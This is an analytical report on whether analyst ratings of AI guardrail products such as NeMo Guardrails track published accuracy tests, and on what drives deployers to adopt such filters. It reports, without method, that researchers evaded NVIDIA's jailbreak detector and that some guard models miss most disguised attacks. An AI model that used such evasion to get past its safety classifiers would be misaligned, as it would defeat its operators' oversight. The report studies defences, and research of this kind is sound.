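NeMo Guardrails is the only tool here with a series of dated ratings from one adviser, Thoughtworks, and two test results came out during that period. In February 2025, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reported that a check modelled on NeMo's improved detection but raised more false alarms. Thoughtworks moved the toolkit from Assess to Trial that April. The same month, Hackett and colleagues reported evading NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, and Thoughtworks moved the toolkit up again within seven months.

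Thoughtworks raised the rating once after a mixed result and once after a weak one, so a weak published result was not enough to stop it from raising the rating. This doesn't show that Thoughtworks ignored the research, since both results concern parts that a deployer can replace.

Demotions are also hard to find in the Radar because, according to Thoughtworks, an entry's movement usually reflects increasing confidence in recommending it. NeMo Guardrails simply dropped out in April 2026, so readers might never have seen a lower rating even if the board had found the later results persuasive.

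Rubinlake is the best counterexample. Its 2026 radar quotes the jailbreak detector's failure rate and places the toolkit in Trial, one ring below Thoughtworks' last rating. But without a Rubinlake rating from before the research, there is no way to tell whether Rubinlake changed its rating.

For the remaining tools, there is little evidence of whether ratings change in response to test results. Gartner gave Palo Alto Networks the same verdict in 2025 and 2026, but no public test of Prisma AIRS seems to have appeared in between, so Gartner was right not to change it. Cisco's strong result in Sendín's test is less than six months old. KuppingerCole was preparing another AI security ranking this autumn that could take the result into account, but Cisco is already an Overall Leader and cannot be placed any higher. A lower placement for Microsoft after its weaker results would be more informative,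 if the new ranking covered the same product.

### NeMo Guardrails in five configurations

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that passes text to a filter and acts on the result. According to Agentic Software Engineering, it works with NVIDIA's NemoGuard content safety model, Llama Guard and many others. A deployer can also have an ordinary language model judge each prompt. The rows of the main table therefore overlap, because a NeMo installation that uses Llama Guard to check prompts will repeat Llama Guard's errors.

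Five published results illustrate how much the choice matters.

| Configuration or component | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check modelled on NeMo's, using the language model Vicuna 13B | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, 2025 | Better detection than Vicuna alone, more false alarms |
| NVIDIA's jailbreak detector | Hackett and colleagues, 2025 | Missed most disguised attacks |
| Default settings | Wavestone, by November 2025 | Flagged every prompt |
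| NemoGuard content safety model, run alone | *Safety Reconstructed*, 2026 | F1 of 0.832 |
| Custom instructions, using DeepSeek-V3 | Yang, 2026 | Stopped 96% of safe actions |

None of these results is the accuracy of NeMo Guardrails itself. The second and fourth are for filters that a deployer can run without the toolkit, and the last mostly reflects Yang's set-up.

Something similar may have happened in Wavestone's test, which used Google's Gemma 2 9B as the language model. When Hu prompted that model to act as a filter, it wrongly flagged 27% of harmless items. If NeMo's check relied on the same model, that error rate can't explain why the check flagged everything. The default instructions, or a fault in the connection between the toolkit and the model, would be a more likely cause. A competent engineer would notice such a fault on the first day and fix it, so the result is weak evidence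 of what Thoughtworks' teams had running in production.

Deployers can also combine filters, for example by blocking a prompt if either of two filters flags it. Suppose the first filter has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and the second has 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of attacks, so its recall is 90%, and it wrongly flags about 3% of harmless prompts. But if the second filter flags only prompts that the first also flags, the pair is no more accurate than the first filter alone. Deployers therefore have to test the combination, even when they have good figures for each filter.

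Advisers usually rate the toolkit on qualities other than jailbreak detection. The consultancy BigData Boutique considers it the best fit for controlling complex conversations over several turns, because its scripting language can set rules for inputs, outputs, retrieved material and the course of the dialogue. A test that counts missed jailbreaks can't confirm or refute that judgment.

Thoughtworks also claimed that the toolkit keeps outputs safe, but whether it does depends on the filter inside. Thoughtworks could have recommended a configuration and given its error rates, or stated that the rating didn't cover detection.

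Running the same model with and without the toolkit would show what the toolkit itself contributes. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* comes close to this by comparing Vicuna's behaviour with and without the NeMo-style check. It reports that the check requires one extra model call per prompt, compared with as many as ten for SmoothLLM, a rival defence. An adviser could use a comparison like this to judge whether the extra protection is worth the delay and the false alarms.

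### Whether the tests agree on an order

Ratings can follow the measured order of tools only if the tests agree on one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders match. For n tools, with d the difference between a tool's two ranks, and with no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

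*Agent Security Benchmark* and Sendín both tested the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On recall, *Agent Security Benchmark* ranks Microsoft first, Google second and Amazon third, while Sendín ranks Google first, Microsoft second and Amazon third. Two services differ by one rank each, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two random orders of three services would match at least this well half the time.

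Other tests disagree on whether Amazon's or Microsoft's service is better. Amazon's had higher recall in the tests by NeuralTrust, by the maker of DKnownAI Guard and by Kang and colleagues, although Kang and colleagues tested Azure's content filter without Prompt Shields. Wavestone also found Amazon's better at blocking attacks. Microsoft's did better in *Agent Security Benchmark* and in Sendín's test. An adviser could cite at least two tests to support ranking either company above the other.

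The results for Azure Content Safety are especially hard to reconcile. Wavestone reports an F1 above 0.80 with no false alarms, which requires a recall of at least 67%. Kang and colleagues measured a recall of at most 13% in any area. Azure's filter doesn't cover most of the subjects in their test, while Wavestone used a public collection of malicious prompts that may suit the filter better.

The tests agree somewhat better on false alarms. In both *Agent Security Benchmark* and Sendín, Amazon's service raised the fewest of the three and Google's the most. Amazon's also raised fewer than Microsoft's in the test by DKnownAI Guard's maker, and the two were about equal in NeuralTrust's. Wavestone is probably the exception, because Microsoft's Azure service raised no false alarms there. Advisers' experience is also more likely to reflect a tool's false alarms than the attacks it misses.

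Academic tests of open guard models are much more consistent. Hu found that WildGuard missed the fewest harmful items, followed by Aegis, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Averaging recall over the twelve areas in Kang and colleagues' results gives the same order, whichever version of Aegis is included. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. Choi and colleagues didn't report Aegis at a matched false positive rate, but the other three models came in the same order at that rate.

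Kang and colleagues' test includes four of the filters in the main table, if Azure's content filter is substituted for Prompt Shields. In all twelve areas, Granite Guardian had the highest F1 score of the four and Azure had the lowest. Llama Guard 4 scored higher than Amazon's service in five areas and lower in seven. However, the recall and F1 of Granite Guardian's 3-billion-parameter version on social media messages suggest that it wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones.

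Small samples are unlikely to explain the disagreements over the commercial services. Hu's ranking of five general-purpose models stayed the same without any one of the seven benchmarks, and about 100 items per benchmark gave nearly the same ranking as 200. Hu ran every model on the same items with the same instructions, whereas testers of commercial services choose their own attacks, languages and sensitivity settings. Advisers could therefore follow a fairly stable ranking for open guard models, which they seldom rate, but not for the commercial services they rate most often.

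### How much eight tools can show

With eight tools, ρ must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The squared differences in rank can then add up to at most 22, compared with an average of about 84 for unrelated orders. If the true correlation between ratings and accuracy were a moderate 0.5, a sample of eight tools would reach significance only about one time in five. With four tools, no result can be significant, because chance alone produces either a perfect match or a perfect reversal one time in 12 (about 8%).

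The table has fewer than eight usable pairs because Granite Guardian has no verdict and Prisma AIRS has no measurement. The other tools have verdicts on different scales, and there is no way to tell whether "Adopt" from Thoughtworks is higher or lower than "Overall Leader" from KuppingerCole. A correlation also needs some tools that advisers rated badly, but nearly all these verdicts are favourable, partly because the comparison starts from well-known tools and advisers seldom publish low ratings.

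Only Care's ranking allows comparisons within one adviser's work. Care lists Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as Overall Leaders, and no vendor as a Follower. Microsoft describes itself as the top Overall Leader on KuppingerCole's chart, but wrongly describes vendors including Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as "challengers or followers".

If Microsoft is right about its position in Care's ranking, two test results conflict with that ranking. Cisco beat Microsoft in Sendín's test, though Sendín's biography mentions work with Cisco. Lakera Guard caught more attacks than Microsoft's service in the test by DKnownAI Guard's maker. Care didn't rate Lakera Guard because Lakera didn't take part, so Lakera's place among the vendors to watch isn't a low mark. But if three tools finished a test in random order, the one a rating had placed first would come last a third of the time.

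The stated reasons for these verdicts are features, adoption, integration and market position. NeMo Guardrails shows that a weak result doesn't always hold back a tool's rating. But one toolkit can't show how advisers usually respond to evidence, and the table can't show how highly rated tools compare with others in accuracy.

In a study of 30 tools, a correlation of only about 0.36 would be statistically significant. The study would need ratings from a single adviser, including some poor ratings, and would have to match each rating to a test of the same product, version and configuration. No adviser has yet published ratings of 30 guardrails, and no tester has measured that many commercial guardrails on the same prompts.

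## How far advice decides what deployers adopt

Ratings that ignore accuracy do little harm if nobody acts on them. If they do influence deployers, they probably do so in four steps. An adviser names a category such as AI runtime defense, vendors announce that they belong to it, buyers draw up shortlists from the adviser's list, and customers or insurers start asking on their forms whether a company has such a product. There is good evidence that analysts define categories and that many large buyers consult them for shortlists, but much less that deployers install guardrails because of analysts' advice.

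### What happens when Gartner names a market

*Constructing IT Markets* (Pollock and Williams, 2009) recounts how Gartner coined the term "enterprise resource planning" (ERP) for software that runs a company's accounts, stock and staffing on one system. In 2000 Gartner declared ERP dead and predicted that ERP II would replace it by 2005. Vendors soon relabelled their existing packages as ERP II but changed the products much less, and the prediction only partly came true.

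In 2000 and 2001, Pollock and Williams also watched a British city council choose software for managing its dealings with residents. Some of the council's staff favoured a young company that the researchers call NewVendor. The council asked Gartner about the vendors it was considering, and a Gartner analyst replied that he had a list of about 500 vendors in this market and NewVendor was not on it. He thought the council would be a guinea pig and said he would not take the risk in its position.

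NewVendor explained that it had not approached analysts because they had no category for its product. Gartner replied that 80–90% of its information came from clients and that no client had ever asked about NewVendor. The council then asked a Gartner analyst with a different specialism for a second opinion. She was impressed by the company and advised the council not to read too much into its absence from the list. As far as Pollock and Williams know, NewVendor never broke into the British market for local government software, and it later began describing its product in conventional terms.

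The NewVendor case shows how a vendor can come under suspicion without anyone testing its product. It can't show that Gartner's list kept NewVendor out, because councils had other reasons to hesitate over a new company with few government customers. Pollock (2012) argues more broadly, in *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously*, that analysts stifle novelty. Something similar could happen to guardrails. The latest entry rules for KuppingerCole's ranking exclude companies that sell only prompt filtering, even a small company with an excellent filter.

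A rating can affect buyers even if they don't believe it. In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams found that Gartner's clients joked about flaws in the Magic Quadrant and used it anyway. They point out that buyers can hardly judge complex business software until they have installed it, so they rely on the vendor's reputation. Deployers have less need to do this with a filter, since they can run a few thousand of their own prompts through one in an afternoon and count the false alarms.

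Vendors believe that ratings affect sales. ZL Technologies sued Gartner over a low placement and lost. It had claimed $132 million in damages and another $1.3 billion in punitive damages, according to Kellblog's *Gartner Sued Over Magic Quadrant for Alleged Damages of $132M* (2009). These figures are a poor estimate of the effect on sales, though, because a company suing for damages wants a large number.

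Five searches found no study measuring how a technology analyst's rating affects a vendor's sales or share price, though one may exist. The nearest result is about stock-market analysts. Pollock and Williams cite the sociologist Ezra Zuckerman, who found that, other things being equal, investors valued a company more highly when the analysts who follow its industry covered it. Those analysts advise people buying shares, so the result may not apply to people buying software.

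A researcher could measure the effect of analyst advice on sales by comparing vendors that narrowly qualified as Leaders in a Gartner Magic Quadrant with vendors that narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in most respects, so a gap in their later sales would probably come from the label. The study would need many quadrants and private sales figures, and it would have to use other markets because Gartner has no Magic Quadrant for guardrails.

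### From announcements to shortlists

Vendors announce almost any mention by an analyst. Gartner published a report on "Cool Vendors" in AI security on 24 September 2025, and Prompt Security, one of the vendors named, posted about it 12 days later. *Prompt Security Named as a 2025 Gartner® Cool Vendor in AI Security* (Macias, 2025) also repeats Gartner's advice to run hands-on pilots and "ignore marketing noise". The post ends with Gartner's standard notice advising buyers not to select only the vendors with the highest ratings or other designations.

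Some companies let only Leaders in Gartner's Magic Quadrant bid for a project, according to Influencer Relations' *Magic Quadrant*, an article for people who manage vendors' dealings with analysts. In *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant*, Andes, who helped write one of these reports at Gartner and now works for a vendor, writes that he sees buying committees every year conclude that a Leader must have the best product. He says the chart rates how companies perform in a market, and that buyers should use Gartner's Critical Capabilities report to compare products. But vendors can give away copies of the Magic Quadrant under licence, while Critical Capabilities is mainly for Gartner's subscribers. Many readers will therefore see the chart without the product comparison.

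Surveys give very different answers on how many buyers use analysts. The Hoffman Agency's *Fast decisions, high stakes* (2026) comes from a PR agency, Ponemon Institute and NOLA Marketing's *New Ponemon NOLA Marketing Study Reveals What Influences Enterprise Cybersecurity Buyers* (2026) from a research institute and a marketing firm, and a third survey from TrustRadius, which hosts user reviews. Demand Gen Report's *TrustRadius* (2026) gives the results of that survey and HG Insights' *Trust More, Verify Everything* (2026) the size of its sample. Gartner has also run a poll on its own website, Gartner's *To what extent does an analyst report influence your final purchase decision?*

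| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hoffman Agency, April 2026 | 500 security buyers in the US, UK, France and Germany | Third parties used to identify and shortlist vendors | 55% use industry analysts |
| Ponemon Institute and NOLA Marketing, 2026 | 320 security buyers | Change in analysts' importance over two years | 56% say it has decreased |
| TrustRadius, January 2026 | 1,862 technology buyers | Resources used to make purchase decisions | 13% used analyst reports |
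| Gartner, undated | 343 participants in an online poll | Influence of an analyst report on the final decision | 22% consider only listed companies, 56% start with those and add others |

All four organisations have an interest in the answer. PR and marketing firms sell vendors ways to reach buyers, TrustRadius competes with analysts for buyers' attention, and people who answer polls on Gartner's website are presumably keener on analysts than most. The wording of the question affects the result at least as much. The Hoffman Agency also asked its 500 respondents which sources they rely on at each stage. Only 32% named analysts for first learning about vendors and 23% for the final selection, so the same survey can support a headline of 55% or 23%.

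The Hoffman Agency also surveyed different buyers from TrustRadius. Its respondents worked at organisations with 4,600 employees on average and had all made a major technology purchase in the past year, whereas TrustRadius surveyed buyers of all sorts of business technology. A ten-person company adding a chatbot to its website almost certainly doesn't pay for Gartner's research, though a bank's security department probably does. TrustRadius's figure was 35% three years earlier, according to CDP Institute's *Just 14% of B2B Tech Buyers Use Analyst Reports* (2025), and this downward trend may be more reliable than the level.

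AI chatbots could still carry analysts' advice to people who never open the reports. G2, another review site, reports that 71% of software buyers rely on chatbots for research and that buyers call them the biggest influence on their shortlists. A chatbot may draw on an analyst's report, a vendor's announcement of it or a blog post repeating the announcement, and the buyer may not notice which. In *The State of Software Buying in 2026* (2026), G2 Digital Markets tells vendors that coverage by review sites and industry experts makes them more visible in chatbots' answers. Surveys that ask people what they read will miss this influence. Chatbots could also spread poorly supported claims, such as the claim that 73% of AI systems are exposed to prompt injection.

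For guardrails, being on a list also matters more than rank. In TrustRadius's survey, 83% of buyers shortlisted three products or fewer. KuppingerCole named seven Product Leaders among nine vendors, so a buyer shortlisting three Leaders would have to drop at least four for some other reason. If Gartner's poll were a fair guide to guardrail buyers, a vendor missing from the report would lose 22% of them before they had looked at its filter.

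### Developers who skip the shortlist

An engineer can install NeMo Guardrails or Llama Guard without a procurement process, and so may never consult an analyst's shortlist. In *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016), Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird found that developers at Microsoft held strong opinions about what makes software better or worse. The developers based these opinions mainly on personal experience rather than research, and the opinions did not always match the data from their own projects.

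TrustRadius's 2025 results for technology buyers are similar. Prior experience was the most common source of information, used by 52%, followed by product demonstrations and user reviews. In Ponemon Institute and NOLA Marketing's survey, peer recommendations came first, at 55%.

If engineers who choose guardrails behave like this, a benchmark paper alone will change few minds. An entry in the Technology Radar may persuade more of them because it reads like a recommendation from an experienced colleague. But it would probably mainly get engineers to try a tool. They would then judge the tool by their own experience, and they would seldom see the attacks it missed.

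### What deployers have installed

The most useful adoption figure comes from *The Attack Surface* (2026), a survey by Darktrace, which sells security products. Darktrace asked respondents which security controls their organisations had put in place against "the risks of Generative AI and LLMs".

| Control | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Access controls based on identity or role | 60% |
| Data loss prevention | 54% |
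| Monitoring models or detecting drift | 42% |
| Allowing only self-hosted tools or models | 41% |
| Blocking public AI tools | 39% |
| Prompt filtering or other input and output controls | 34% |

The last row is the closest to guardrails, but it is broad. A company could count a filter on its own customer-service assistant, a filter on what its employees type into ChatGPT, or a limit on prompt length. Gartner estimates that 5% to 20% of the target market uses AI runtime defense. That figure is lower, perhaps because it covers only one class of products, while Darktrace's question also covers free and built-in filters.

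The order is more informative than the percentages. Most companies already had access controls and data loss prevention for other software, so extending them to AI was easy. The order also roughly matches McKinsey's advice, which puts access rules first and treats filters as a supplement. Thoughtworks advised in October 2024 that every application should have guardrails, but on these figures most organisations had either not heard that advice or not followed it.

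*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor companies' systems for attacks, found a recurring gap between the safeguards they advocated for language models and those they used. Participants proposed fine-tuning, for example, but none had done it. Policies did not always work either. One participant reported that employees forwarded data to private email accounts so that they could use ChatGPT. The researchers did not design the study to compare how far organisations had got with deployment, so it doesn't show how common the gap is, but it is a reason not to assume that people have adopted the safeguards they support.

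Purchases seem likely to rise. In The Hoffman Agency's survey, 8% of respondents' organisations had invested in AI security in the past 12 months, and 30% expected to in the next 12. But the agency uses "AI security" to mean both securing AI models and security tools that use AI, so some of the 30% may be planning to buy an AI assistant for their security analysts.

Gartner forecast in August 2026 that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. AI application security and AI gateways, the two categories most likely to contain guardrails, make up $759 million of the 2026 total, or 27%. Almost half of the total falls under "other". The forecast leaves out the value of free toolkits. It also can't show whether advice caused any of the spending, since companies might have bought the same products even if Gartner had never named the market.

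A forecast can, however, encourage what it predicts. *The Business of Expectations*, by Pollock and Williams, describes organisations that produce and sell knowledge about the future. A head of security who reads that guardrails will be mainstream within two years may buy one to avoid being among the last. Gartner's analyst gives a different reason for the growth, expecting adoption to speed up as runtime protection and gateways "become more reliable". For that to happen, buyers would need a way to tell that the products had improved, most obviously published error rates.

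### Guardrails that reassure the customer

A company that sells an AI product has a reason to install a guardrail even if it doesn't fear attacks, because its customers may ask for one. Lee makes much the same argument in a March 2026 note for Gartner, which recommends guardrails as a way to speed up sales. Lee also reports that chief executives of technology companies rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent strategic priorities. Only the note's abstract is public, so outsiders can't check how Gartner concluded that guardrails speed up sales or why it predicts that they will "protect" 75% of new AI deals.

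The argument is plausible. G2's *2026 Buyer Behavior Report* (2026) found that review by the buyer's IT security staff is the biggest source of delay once a buyer has a shortlist, named by 39%. A seller that can immediately answer the reviewers' questions about prompt injection should get through sooner. But reviewers also ask about passwords, backups and where the seller stores data, so the figure doesn't show how much of the delay a guardrail would remove.

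A reviewer can both reassure customers and protect them by asking the right question. A form that asks only whether the product has a guardrail doesn't distinguish between filters. In Sendín's Dutch test, Cisco's filter caught more than twice as many harmful prompts as Amazon's, but a seller using either could truthfully answer yes. The seller would have good reason to pick whichever was cheaper or easier to install. If the form asked for recall and the false positive rate on a named set of prompts, the seller would have to find out how well its filter performed on them.

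Insurers could have a larger effect than any analyst, because a question on an application form reaches companies that have never heard of Gartner. An insurer could use Gartner's term "AI runtime defense" on its form, and the category would then influence purchases even if few buyers read Gartner's report. Neither G2 nor Lee reports that the forms name a category, so their findings are at most indirect evidence that this happens.

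Forrester's *The State of Business Buying* describes buyers as under "immense pressure" to justify their spending, and advises sellers to make sure that trusted outsiders can validate their claims. An engineer who has already chosen a filter may therefore also use a favourable rating to get the purchase approved. A survey would record that the buyer used an analyst's report, although the report had not changed the choice. Forrester also found that 78% of buyers making purchases of $10 million or more run a trial first, but filters are cheap, so few guardrail purchases will be near that size.

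### Defaults, laws, prices and incidents

Deployers may also adopt guardrails for reasons unrelated to advice. If a cloud platform switches on a filter for every customer, a deployer gets a guardrail without doing anything. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, gives some idea of how many deployers could be in that position. Microsoft was the AI vendor named most often, in 98 reports from 2025, followed by Google with 47, Amazon with 42 and OpenAI with 38. Many of the companies that named a vendor may be using whatever filters it provides. But only 19% of the reports named any vendor, and a company that names Microsoft may only have bought an office assistant for its staff.

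If deployers accept defaults, they will usually use their cloud provider's filter and change filters when they move to another cloud. If they follow ratings, many of Microsoft's customers will have paid extra for a highly rated product from another company. A survey could show which is happening by asking deployers which filter and cloud they use and whether they compared alternatives. The answer matters most to deployers with unusual needs, such as a bank whose cloud provider's filter doesn't cover fraud.

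Laws and regulations push companies towards buying security products in general. In The Hoffman Agency's survey, 47% named regulatory demands as a reason for new purchases. BCG (2026) surveyed 302 heads of information security with the research firm GLG, and attributes the growth in security budgets to AI and compliance requirements. But a company can meet a duty to protect customers' data in several ways, including by giving the assistant no access to the data. Advice may matter more where a law is vague, because a company that bought what analysts recommend can argue that it took reasonable care.

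Price probably has more effect on which guardrail a deployer picks than on whether it uses one. The Hoffman Agency found that 89% of buyers said value for money had a medium or high impact on their choice of vendor, and the same share said this of easy integration. A filter from the deployer's existing cloud provider is easy to integrate and often well priced. An open-source toolkit has no licence fee, but someone has to set it up and pay for the model calls.

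In The Hoffman Agency's survey, 49% of respondents named an attack as a reason to buy security products. The question covered all kinds of security technology, however, and these buyers most commonly worry about phishing and malware. Incidents involving generative AI are rarer. Lakera, which sells guardrails, found in its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* that 15% of respondents reported one in the past year.

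Even if every one of those organisations had responded by installing a filter, they would make up less than half of the 34% that use filters in Darktrace's survey, assuming the samples are comparable. This is only a rough check, because the two surveys covered different people in different years. It also leaves out companies that acted after reading about someone else's incident, though such reports are themselves a form of advice.

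These explanations can all be true at once. A regulation may lead a company to look for protection, an analyst's category may shape what kind of product it looks for, and its cloud provider may then supply the product. In that case the analyst would have influenced the decision to have a guardrail but not which product the company chose. The surveys can't separate these influences, because their questions cover security purchases in general and respondents can pick several reasons.

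### Counting downloads before and after a rating

A more direct test would compare monthly downloads of the NeMo Guardrails toolkit before and after Thoughtworks rated it Assess in April 2024, Trial in April 2025 and Adopt in November 2025. The Python Package Index, from which programmers install the toolkit, makes download counts public. Rubinlake's count of about 446,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026 isn't enough for this comparison, because it is a single figure from after all three ratings.

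Comparing downloads before and after the promotion would overstate the Radar's effect, because Thoughtworks gave growing use as a reason for promoting the toolkit. If downloads were already growing by 8% a month, the total for the six months after a promotion would be 59% higher than for the six months before it, even if nobody had read the Radar. The researcher should therefore check whether growth sped up after the promotion. But this check could miss a real effect, since Thoughtworks may promote a tool just after a burst of interest, when growth would have slowed anyway.

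Comparing NeMo Guardrails with a similar toolkit that received no new rating would control for growth across the whole field, but not for the effect of NVIDIA's own releases. Thoughtworks cited three new NVIDIA services when it moved the toolkit to Trial. The last two promotions were also only seven months apart, so the period after one largely overlaps with the period before the other.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Companies often set up their systems to reinstall every package each time an engineer changes the code, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads. The totals also include engineers who read the Radar, try the toolkit for an hour and delete it.

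The toolkit's removal from the Radar in April 2026 may be a better event to study than its promotions. Thoughtworks removes entries to make room, so the timing of a removal should depend less than that of a promotion on how many people were using the toolkit. If being listed brings in new users, the toolkit's growth should have slowed after April relative to similar toolkits. A large effect should be visible in the monthly counts, though a small one could be hard to detect because the old entry is still online and engineers may remember it.
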